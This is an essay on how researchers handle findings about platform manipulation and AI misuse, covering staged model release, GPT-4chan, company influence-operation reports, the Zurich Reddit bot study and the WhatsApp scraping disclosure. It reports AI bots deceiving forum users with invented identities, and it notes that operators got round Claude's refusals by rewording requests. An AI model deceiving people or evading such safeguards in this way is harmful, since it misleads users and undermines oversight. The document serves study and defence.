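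A detector can learn from samples of a generator's output, which weakens the case for releasing the generator itself. In May 2019 OpenAI published a collection of texts from all four versions of GPT-2 while still withholding the two largest versions. A researcher who has built a convincing bot could similarly give platforms samples of its posts and keep the bot private. But OpenAI acknowledged that its detector could also help adversaries, who could use it to check whether their own text would evade detection.

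Detectors also lose accuracy when someone changes the generator. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover missed much more of GPT-2's writing after they retrained GPT-2 on extremist texts, although it still flagged a small share and rarely mislabeled human writing as machine-written. Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to rely more on how accounts behave, such as how fast they write and how many share an IP address.

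That prediction has held up well at one large company. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), every covert influence network it describes used generative AI in some form, and investigators found the networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. Meta can't count the networks it missed, so this doesn't show that these methods catch everything. But it suggests that the ability to recognise machine-written text, the main benefit Zellers and colleagues expected from release, has mattered less than they hoped.

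### GPT-4chan

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher held back almost nothing. Kilcher further trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on 134.5 million posts from a notoriously hateful board on the forum 4chan (Mellor, 2022, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*). He then used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post more than 30,000 messages on 4chan without telling readers that they came from a bot. Kilcher also released the model, and later called the project a prank.

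On 21 June 2022, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment (The Gradient, 2022). By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including those of people at DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. The signatories accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect it, but they objected to deploying it among people who did not know what they were talking to.

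Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* called the letter "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" against Kilcher, a single independent researcher. This objection has some merit, because he was working without a laboratory's review process and the field had few agreed rules to break. But he deceived forum users just as much as a large laboratory would have by doing the same thing.

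Withholding the model would probably have done little to stop skilled attackers, since GPT-J and the posts were both public, but it would have kept a finished tool from less skilled people. The harm to the forum's users came from the posting, and no decision about publication could have undone it.

### Guidance for AI researchers

The GPT-2 debate led researchers to look for rules that others could reuse. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) traced how research on generating or manipulating text, images, audio and video can lead to harm, and reviewed how other fields manage risky findings. Their proposals include regular workshops at major conferences and new institutions to support release practices. They argue that without such support, careful release would be onerous and error-prone for each research group.

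OpenAI had to negotiate extensively for every partnership over GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues suggested checking researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, much as genomics researchers share data. They also wanted laboratories to tell each other more about unpublished work, since holding a model back makes little sense if another group is about to publish the same thing.

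In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It asked researchers to discuss possible harms openly in their papers, and research leaders to review those harms early in a project and praise staff who point them out. The other recommendations concern conferences and journals. The Partnership cited biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of fields that routinely handle dangerous information.

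Software researchers can adopt a 45- or 90-day disclosure deadline from an existing policy, but AI researchers have no standard length for a staged release, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) confirms. Disclosure deadlines press vendors to act, while a lab staging a release is waiting for evidence that misuse is manageable, and OpenAI had to judge for itself when it had enough.

### Reports on influence operations

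AI companies now routinely decide what to disclose, because they keep finding influence operations among their customers. They publish a good deal about who ran an operation and what it did, but less about how they caught it.

| Company and report | Number of accounts | Measure of reach | Technical traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | "A cluster" | Breakout Scale, follower numbers | Names the website and some channels |
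| Anthropic, September 2026 | Given for several operations | Breakout Scale | Publishes samples, shares more with partners |
| Meta, August 2026 | Exact, by type of account | Followers and advertising spending | Posts indicators in a public repository |

The Breakout Scale has six categories. An operation in Category One stays within one community on one platform, and the higher categories describe wider exposure.

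OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) omits the number of accounts OpenAI banned but describes what their operators asked for, including that ChatGPT hide signs that they were Russian. The accounts very likely originated in Russia and had written posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which the report names. The institute was a supposed think tank whose website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in ways that flattered Russia. Investigators checked 36 articles attributed to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

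The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* records that the institute disputed press coverage of the findings. Readers can check part of the accusation against public evidence. They can compare the copied articles with the originals, and UNICEF has denied the institute's claim that the two were partners. But nobody outside OpenAI can read the conversations that tie the posts to Russian operators, so readers have to trust the company about that link. OpenAI says it can't determine how those operators relate to several people in Israel who may also have represented the institute.

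OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines and a Russian one that ran a research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI shared information on both with the authorities and put the Russian operation in Category Five, the highest it had yet recorded for an operation it disrupted. The centre's local employees seem not to have known whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), so publicly naming everyone involved could have harmed innocent people.

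Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations. It traces one to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the sites' stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people seem to have read them. Anthropic published a sample of the sites and an identifier that connects them, and made the full list of sites and accounts available separately.

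Anthropic doesn't explain why it printed only a sample. It may have wanted to avoid exposing accounts it had included by mistake, or telling the operators exactly what it had found. Meta's public repository lists indicators for the operations in its report, which helps small research groups that no company would think to contact. The operators can read the indicators too, but they learn little from those for accounts that Meta has already removed.

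Private sharing can work quickly. In early 2025 Google's analysts gave Meta information about part of a covert network, and Meta found and removed the network's accounts before they built a real audience, according to Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). Each company sees a different part of an operation. Anthropic may see operators planning a campaign and writing its material, but it loses sight of the campaign once it goes live, when a social platform can start to see it. Google can combine several views. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the company's Gemini models, its own research, and break-ins investigated by its security company, Mandiant.

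Anthropic and Meta both describe their detection methods only in general terms, such as "behavioral signals". That is sensible, since an operator who knew the exact signals could avoid them, but outsiders then can't check how often the detectors fail or wrongly flag real users. Anthropic points out that the cases it reports are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse, so readers can't infer from them how common influence operations are.

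Anthropic is more open about where its safeguards failed. A company selling election manipulation in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X, reworded requests that Claude had refused and kept building its platform. Publishing this shows other attackers that rewording can help, though most would try it anyway. It also gives other developers a weakness to look for in their own models.

A researcher who demonstrates an attack on a platform can copy only part of this practice. These companies have a culprit to expose, and can report the culprit's websites and fake experts without teaching readers much about how to carry out an attack. The researcher's main finding is the method itself, which leaves less to publish that is both interesting and safe.

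### Mythos Preview and the choice of who gets access

In 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations. This is gated access, in which the owner gives withheld material only to people it has checked. The Mythos release resembles an embargo more than GPT-2's did, because the organisations could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model, whereas GPT-2's early partners could only study the problem.

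Critics object that this favours the chosen firms, which can secure their products first while competitors and small open-source projects wait. They also object that the company choosing the firms may want their business. Solaiman and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that private sharing should avoid conflicts of interest and should not excessively harm researchers with little computing power. Like CERT/CC, they expected each added partner to make a leak more likely.

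*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests letting a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Outside testers would have less reason to fear losing their access after reporting something embarrassing. Going first would still be an advantage, but the board could give it to the organisations whose repairs protect the most people, whether or not they are customers. The objection seems strong when a company chooses alone, but much weaker when applied to gated access in general. If a few firms maintain software that billions of people use, helping those firms first may well be the best way to protect everyone else.

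There is little evidence that restriction prevented misuse. Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving its Fable or Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026, an attempt to copy a model's abilities illicitly. However, Mythos also has safeguards against harmful requests, and Anthropic's report covers only selected cases. Attackers in the report accomplished a lot with models anyone could use, including an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

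Early access to a model like Mythos Preview would help a social platform most with flaws in its own code, and hardly at all with how easily people are persuaded.

### How much time withholding buys

GPT-2 gives the clearest measure of how long withholding a model delays public access to similar ones. A similar model became public about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The delay can be much shorter. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service and planned to release the weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone run the model) later. The weights leaked after 12 days, leaving little time to study the model's social effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which reports the leak, says that substantial research on such effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

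These two delays ended for different reasons. Limiting access to a small group reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't stop outsiders from rebuilding a system. Rebuilding takes longer when it requires more skill and money. Students needed months to rebuild GPT-2, even with a published description and a small version to start from. Many platform attacks don't need a large model, so somebody could probably repeat one within days of learning the idea.

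It is harder to establish whether the delay did any good. During its nine months, OpenAI published samples for people building detectors and learned that readers forgive errors in a plausible story. It also saw little sign of planned misuse, but it couldn't compare this with what would have happened if it had released GPT-2 in full in February 2019. The low-skilled users it could observe might have done no more harm with the largest version than with the smallest.

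Professional operators did eventually adopt generative AI. Meta says it has gone from an occasional tactic of the best-resourced groups to a near-standard one, a change the company noticed even over the past twelve months. A nine-month delay in 2019 can't have made much difference to that. A delay could matter more for a specific attack on a specific platform, where an identifiable group of engineers needs the time to do a known job.

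## Testing an attack on a live platform

Researchers need evidence that an attack works before they can warn a platform about it. If they deceive or harm users to get that evidence, the platform may treat them as attackers, and they may find nobody willing to publish the results. This happened in 2025 to a University of Zurich team that had measured how well accounts secretly run by AI could change people's minds on Reddit.

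Researchers can test an attack on archived data, on a simulated platform, with their own accounts on the real platform, or on live users. Tests later in this list are usually more realistic, but they also affect more people who never agreed to take part.

### Archived data and simulated platforms

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that OpenAI has measured the persuasiveness of its models with downloaded posts from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Nobody on the forum had to read the models' arguments. A test like this can compare a model's replies with the ones people wrote, but it can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind or whether Reddit would have caught an account posting the model's replies. Archives are more useful for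 studying attacks that have already happened, such as a faked trend, because the attackers' posts may still be in the data.

People can object even to research on old posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that its authors retracted after the community they had studied complained. It also cites a 2021 study which found that only 13.9% of papers using Reddit data mentioned an institutional review board (a US research ethics committee) or something similar.

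A simulated platform lets researchers observe how people react without involving bystanders. The four experiments in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covered 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people without putting a bot on anyone's forum. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and champion debaters did, even when the humans chose their topics and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

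Conversations set up for an experiment may overstate how persuasive a hidden bot would be. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different versions of a chatbot. One version argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing its purpose. After eight weeks it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) also argues that AI has not been as persuasive in the real world as in studies. Kalla's experiment shows that researchers can test hidden persuasion on a purpose-built service, though such a test can't show whether a platform would detect the bot.

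Simulations can also affect the people who take part. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which merely asking people about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the questions offered an alternative explanation.

### Researchers' own accounts

Testing whether a platform catches fake accounts requires creating some on it. Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues did this for *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024) on X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn. The team, based mainly at the University of Notre Dame, created the accounts by hand, then used a program to log in and publish AI-generated content.

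The posts were deliberately dull. Most consisted of the word "test", and the TikTok post showed the Cliffs of Moher with the caption "test". On Reddit the bot posted in a private forum the team had created. The bots didn't comment on, like or share anyone's posts. The team consulted its institutional review board beforehand. From 10 June to 31 July 2024 the researchers checked whether any platform had flagged or removed the posts.

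The paper's abstract concludes that every platform failed to detect and prevent the bots, but the detailed results show that Meta's platforms did detect some of the accounts. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three of the team's accounts as fake before a fourth got through. Threads, which relies on Instagram accounts, also asked the fourth account to verify a phone number. Reddit had no rule to enforce against what the bot did in its private forum.

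The study shows that a bot can get through, but it tested too few accounts to measure how often. If a platform catches 90% of such accounts, the chance that at least one of four gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A single success on X is even less informative, because a platform that catches half of all fake accounts would miss a lone test account half the time.

The safeguards also limited what the study could find. As Radivojevic and colleagues acknowledge, nobody could recognise the word "test" as the work of an AI, so the posts couldn't show whether platforms can detect machine-written text. Human moderators also had no reason to examine the posts closely. Still, the study supports its main practical point, that one person with modest programming skills can run an automated account, and it did almost no harm to users.

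The paper doesn't mention telling the platforms. A list of the surviving accounts would have let each company check its own records and work out why it had missed them.

### The Zurich experiment

The Zurich team wanted to know whether people change their minds when they argue with an AI they take for a person. Between November 2024 and March 2025, it had AI accounts reply to posts on r/changemyview, which has almost four million members. The person who starts a discussion there can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view.

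In their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers describe randomly assigning each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised condition, it also received the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the writer's earlier posts. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

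| Source of the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The draft describes this as three to six times the human rate. It also reports that the personalised AI earned deltas at a higher rate than about 99% of users.

These rates are less reliable than they look. The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478, because the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted. If the quality of an argument affected whether people deleted their posts, the rates could be much too high or much too low. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) adds that the comparison assumes no human user was getting help from AI. A delta also records what someone felt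 like awarding at the time, and people on this forum have asked for counterarguments. This may partly explain why the results look so much stronger than Kalla's.

The personalised AI was barely more persuasive than the generic one, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The team profiled people without their knowledge, and this produced no clear gain.

The experiment was also larger than its main finding required. A standard formula for the number of observations needed in each of two groups is

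n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 17% from 3% takes about 70 posts per condition, or about 150 if more than half get deleted. Three conditions would have needed roughly 450 posts, less than half of what the team used. The researchers couldn't have known the size of the effect beforehand, but they could have planned to check partway through and stop early. Detecting the tiny difference between personalised and generic replies would have taken more than 15,000 posts per condition, so the experiment had no realistic chance of measuring it.

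The draft warns that AI-run accounts could blend into online communities, noting that no user raised concerns that the comments came from an AI. But within two weeks, Reddit had detected 21 of the researchers' initial 34 accounts and hidden their posts from other users, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The remaining 13 accounts together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that gets about 7,000. The draft leaves out the bans, although the 62% catch rate is probably one of the most useful things the experiment revealed about the platform.

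The content of the comments caused much of the anger. In a public post, the forum's moderators listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (CMV Mod Team, 2025, in *META*). The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, but one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The instructions for the profiling model also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

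### What the ethics committee approved

The draft says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers applied in April 2024 for a project of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The university says, however, that the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. This advice was not legally binding, and the team broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. The moderators say that the researchers had originally planned arguments based on values and switched to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

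The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. They described the message as the study's "disclosure step", apologised for breaking the rules, and supplied a list of accounts and a draft of the results. They also asked to debrief the forum, which means telling its members what had been done to them and why. The moderators asked for a public apology and asked the researchers not to publish, but the researchers refused.

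The moderators then complained to the university, whose ethics committee issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but declined to oppose publication. After more than a month of discussion, the moderators told the forum's users about the study on 26 April. Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced that the company was sending "formal legal demands" to the university and the team. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Lee said the study had violated Reddit's user agreement and that Reddit had banned all the accounts involved.

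By 30 April the researchers had decided not to publish. They later apologised in full and said they had permanently stopped using the data. Sen and colleagues write that Reddit brought legal action, but the reports from 2025 mention only demands and a possible lawsuit.

### Whether the findings should have stayed unpublished

The moderators argued that publication would encourage other researchers to experiment on communities without permission, and that blocking the paper was a reasonable penalty. They also doubted that the study showed anything new. The university replied that the project gave important insights at minimal risk, so suppressing the paper would be disproportionate.

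The moderators' case against publication depends mostly on deterrence, because publishing the paper would not have deceived anyone again. Deterrence seems plausible, since academics need publications and a team that expects to lose its paper has a good reason to ask first. But withholding the paper had a drawback that the moderators didn't discuss. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft, and news outlets reported its striking percentages. The claims spread anyway, while outsiders lost the chance to check them, for example by looking at the 583 posts missing from the analysis.

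Releasing the full data would have been a poor remedy, since users who never agreed to take part could fairly object to that too. The team could instead have given Reddit and the moderators a short account of which bots survived and for how long, with nothing about individual users. This would have helped the platform but earned the researchers little academic credit.

The loss also looks smaller now than it did in 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues have since tested AI against much stronger human opponents, and Kalla has tested eight weeks of hidden persuasion. We can't infer exactly what happens on a forum from either result, but together they answer many of the questions that made the Zurich study seem urgent.

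### A precedent from Linux

Software researchers had a similar dispute in 2021. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to show that someone could slip vulnerabilities into Linux through its public review process. They used false names to send the maintainers a few "hypocrite commits", small code changes that appear to fix one problem but introduce another. The researchers said they told the maintainers about the flaws before anyone could merge the changes.

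The researchers had not asked the Linux maintainers for permission or, at first, sought approval from their university's review board, which later decided that the work was not research on human subjects. The board seems to have overlooked that the experiment tested whether people would notice flaws in patches. In April 2021, after the same research group submitted another batch of doubtful patches, a senior Linux maintainer banned contributions from the whole university. Volunteers then rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

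The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board concluded that reviewers had rejected or ignored all the invalid patches. As in Zurich, the defenders had done better than the researchers' account suggested, and the people who had to clean up afterwards had not agreed to help.

Companies avoid this problem when they test their own staff with fake phishing emails, because a manager approves the test without the employees knowing. Researchers could make the same arrangement with a software project's leaders or a forum's moderators. The moderators in the Zurich case say they would have refused if the team had asked. They do help researchers who approach them first, but they objected to this study because nobody had asked them and because it manipulated members instead of observing them.

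### What the law protects

Tests with fake or automated accounts usually break a platform's terms of service. Researchers in the United States long worried that breaking these terms was also a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (Krafft, Macy and Pentland, 2016), an early guide to using bots in social experiments, treated the question as unsettled.

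The risk of prosecution is now much lower. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not misusing parts that are open. It did not decide whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can. A federal district court had already ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that researchers would not violate the act by creating fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination.

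In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, when the researcher uses the findings mainly to make such systems safer. Under the policy, merely using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids them should not lead to federal charges either. The Notre Dame bots fit this policy fairly well, but a hidden attempt to change people's political views fits it badly, because a reader's openness to argument isn't a security flaw in the ordinary sense.

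The policy is a narrow safe harbour, meaning a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from legal action. It binds only federal prosecutors, so a state can still bring charges and the platform can still sue. The department can also change it. Some companies promise not to sue people who follow their bug bounty rules, but these promises generally cover flaws in code and may not extend to experiments on users.

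Platforms can still sue for breach of contract. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court found in 2022 that collecting public profiles probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year, a lower court held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data automatically and using fake accounts. hiQ was a business, but the reasoning could also apply to a university.

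Companies have also acted against people who study them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research into hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the organisation for its speech, and X appealed. X also sued Media Matters, which had used test accounts to show advertisements appearing beside extremist posts. Even a researcher with a good defence may have to spend years and a great deal of money fighting a lawsuit.

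Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

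Article 40 could make some live tests unnecessary. Researchers could use a platform's internal records to measure how long fake accounts survive, without creating more of them. But Article 40 doesn't authorise researchers to create fake accounts or experiment on users, and it wouldn't have helped the Zurich team, because it didn't cover Reddit at the time.

### A checklist before testing

Sen and colleagues base their advice on medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers, where researchers also create the risk. The following checklist combines Sen and colleagues' advice with lessons from the cases above.

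- Use the least intrusive setting that can answer the question, and write down why a safer one can't. Archived data won't reveal whether a platform catches bots, but a few silent accounts might.
- Ask participants for consent. US rules let a review board waive it only if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable otherwise. Participants should also be told afterwards where appropriate. Expecting people to refuse doesn't make it impracticable to ask.
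- If individual consent would spoil the test, get permission from the platform or the forum's moderators. Return to the ethics committee whenever the design changes, even if its advice isn't binding.
- Limit how many people see the material, how often they see it and how upsetting it can be. Calculate the smallest useful sample first. Krafft and colleagues distinguish between leaving out a fact and telling an outright lie, and inventing a history of sexual abuse is well over that line.
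- Set stopping rules before the first post, and give someone outside the team the power to apply them. Good reasons to stop include a distressed user, an objection from a moderator, or a result that is already clear. A wave of bans should at least pause the test. In Zurich this would have happened within two weeks.
- Plan the debriefing before the test begins, and agree on it with the moderators. Krafft and colleagues suggest posting a notice on the bot's profile, but users may never see it if the platform has removed the account. A direct message to each person who replied is more reliable, and it should explain how to withdraw their data.
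- Collect as little personal data as possible, and set a date for deleting it. Counts of successes and bans are usually enough for the analysis. The researchers who harvested WhatsApp account data deleted it before they published.

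## Reporting the attack to the platform

Once researchers have shown that an attack works, they need to reach someone at the platform who understands the finding and can act on it. At a large company, this can take much longer than the repair. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues sent Meta their first report in September 2024 (*Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, 2025). After 359 days, Meta asked to speak to them, and about five weeks later the two sides confirmed that the fixes worked.

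### What a useful report contains

On 15 July 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for software makers and online services that receive reports of security flaws, but researchers can also use it to see what a company wants in a report. According to the guidance, the ideal report has a minimal proof of concept, a written explanation and an assessment of the impact.

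The impact assessment is probably the most important part of the report, because the person reading it has many others to get through. Meta received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024, or about 27 a day (*Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025). AI has since made software flaws much easier to find. *Policy Pulse* (disclose.io, 2026) cites a count of roughly 1,500 serious flaws disclosed in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. A report should therefore open with what an attacker could do, and to how many people. "One person can make any phrase trend nationally" is easier to rank against other work than a description of a missing check.

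The evidence to include in a report depends on the weakness. For example, nobody can reproduce a past trend, but the platform can check a list of the accounts involved and when they acted against its own logs.

| Weakness | Evidence the platform can check | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Steps that reproduce it on a test account | Security team |
| Ranking or trends | Topics, times and accounts behind several false trends | Security team and the engineers who run the ranking |
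| Fake accounts | List of accounts with their dates of activity | Trust-and-safety staff |
| Persuasion by hidden AI accounts | The accounts, how many people they reached, and results without names | Trust-and-safety staff and forum moderators |
| An AI model that helps the attacker | The requests, the replies and the model's version | The model's developer |

The researcher should also identify any accounts they ran, so that staff don't mistake a test for a real campaign. The platform needs to know what personal data the researcher holds, who else has heard about the attack, and when the researcher plans to publish.

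### Where to send it, and what bug bounties exclude

CISA and its partners recommend that every website carry a file called security.txt, which gives the address for security reports. They advise companies to keep these reports away from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. A company should reply within two or three business days, send regular updates and let the researcher check the fix. It should not make researchers sign blanket non-disclosure agreements. *Policy Pulse* calls the guidance "soft law", which a researcher can quote to a slow platform but can't enforce.

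Many platforms receive reports through a bug bounty, and the bounty's scope can determine how a report is handled. Meta's programme covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Messenger and WhatsApp. Meta may reward reports of flaws that create a security or privacy risk, but it excludes "spam or social engineering techniques". It lists such attacks among the main reasons for closing a report as invalid, and says it knows about the risks and does its best to prevent them. It also describes posting content as a core feature of Facebook. Under these rules, using a network of fake accounts to push a slogan does not count as exploiting a bug.

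Meta does treat manipulation as a security threat elsewhere. It reports on its transparency site that it has taken down more than 200 networks since 2017, including covert influence operations, and it shares findings with outside researchers. The exclusion therefore determines which reports earn a bounty and doesn't mean that Meta considers manipulation harmless.

Meta doesn't explain why it treats software flaws and fake accounts separately. One likely reason is that fixing a software flaw removes it, while new fake accounts keep appearing, and people could create some themselves to claim a bounty. A researcher who finds a network of fake accounts should report it to the platform's investigators. If the network also exploits a flaw in the platform's own systems, the bounty team is more likely to accept a separate report on that flaw.

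Scraping, the automated collection of user data, is a borderline case. According to Meta's *Expanding Our Bug Bounty Program to Address Scraping* (2021), the company began rewarding reports of scraping methods in December 2021, even when the data was public. It first opened the scheme to a group of highly ranked researchers. It also accepted reports that a service lacked proper rate limits, which cap how many requests someone can make in a given period. But its terms still forbade automated collection, so Meta invited researchers to report missing limits without letting them demonstrate the problem at full scale.

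Meta also runs a *Data Abuse Bounty Program*, but it rewards people who already know that an outside app has misused Facebook or Instagram data, so it isn't relevant here. It explicitly excludes scraping and cases involving WhatsApp.

### WhatsApp

WhatsApp shows its users which of their phone contacts have accounts. Gegenhuber's team at the University of Vienna found that they could use this feature to check more than 100 million phone numbers an hour. They confirmed 3.5 billion accounts this way and collected the profile pictures and short descriptions that people had left public. Two other groups had demonstrated smaller versions of the problem in papers published in 2012 and 2021.

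| Date | What happened | Days since first report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Researchers report that parts of WhatsApp have few or no rate limits | 0 |
| 24 September 2024 | Meta promises to forward their paper to engineers | 19 |
| 28 March 2025 | Second report warns that someone could collect phone numbers; Meta marks it as a duplicate two days later | 204 |
| 14 April 2025 | Third report says that large-scale collection has succeeded; Meta sends a questionnaire, then closes the report as "not applicable" | 221 |
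| 16 April 2025 | Researchers reopen the report and state the speed they achieved | 223 |
| 17 April 2025 | Meta says that its security team has made an initial evaluation | 224 |
| 18 July 2025 | Researchers confirm that the attack still works | 316 |
| 9 August 2025 | Researchers announce a plan to publish by the end of the month | 338 |
| 22 August 2025 | Researchers send a preprint and name 4 September as the publication date | 351 |
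| 30 August 2025 | Meta asks them to postpone and invites them to a call | 359 |
| Early October 2025 | Researchers and WhatsApp confirm that the fixes work | About 395 |

A 90-day deadline counted from the first report would have expired on 4 December 2024. Holding Meta to that date would be slightly unfair, because the researchers had not yet started collecting phone numbers. Their first report was about rate limits in general, and the attached paper described a different attack and mentioned rate limits as a remedy.

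The second report is a better starting point because it explicitly warned about phone numbers. A 90-day deadline set from that report would have ended on 26 June 2025, and Meta's invitation came on day 155. A deadline set from the third report, which said that the attack had worked, would have ended on 13 July, and the invitation came on day 138. Measured from either report, the fixes took about twice as long as a 90-day deadline allows.

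Most of that time went on getting the right people to read the report. Once Meta engaged, the remaining work took about five weeks, although WhatsApp had already begun developing some of the countermeasures. Meta's *Hacker Plus Program* defines a "not applicable" report as one that doesn't describe a valid security issue, in Meta's sole judgement. That label was strange for a report about missing rate limits, because Meta had started accepting such reports more than three years earlier. Meta later said it was improving how it sorts complex academic submissions.

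The researchers could have made the danger clearer sooner. They began measuring in mid-December 2024 but first warned Meta about the collection of phone numbers more than three months later. The University of Vienna says they reported their findings "promptly", which somewhat overstates their speed. They had reason to be frustrated, because Meta had sent one reply and then nothing of substance. Still, a short report in December with phone numbers in the title might have avoided the confusion with their earlier paper.

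The researchers also waited until August 2025 to give Meta a publication date. Eight days after they named the exact day, Meta asked for a call. The date may have pressured Meta to respond, or the preprint may finally have reached someone who understood it. Either way, the researchers probably lost several months by not setting a date in the spring.

### Why the researchers agreed to wait

Gegenhuber and colleagues saw publishing without Meta's cooperation as a last resort. They knew it could help others copy the attack, but they couldn't rule out that someone was already using it. While Meta seemed unwilling to act, users could protect themselves only by changing their privacy settings or leaving WhatsApp, and they wouldn't know to do either without a warning. In August the researchers offered Meta more time if it took steps to fix the problem.

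Meta's call met that condition, because waiting could now lead to a repair that protected everyone, including people who would never hear about the paper. The researchers met the company three times between 2 and 8 September, agreed to postpone, supplied a proof of concept and later helped to test the fixes.

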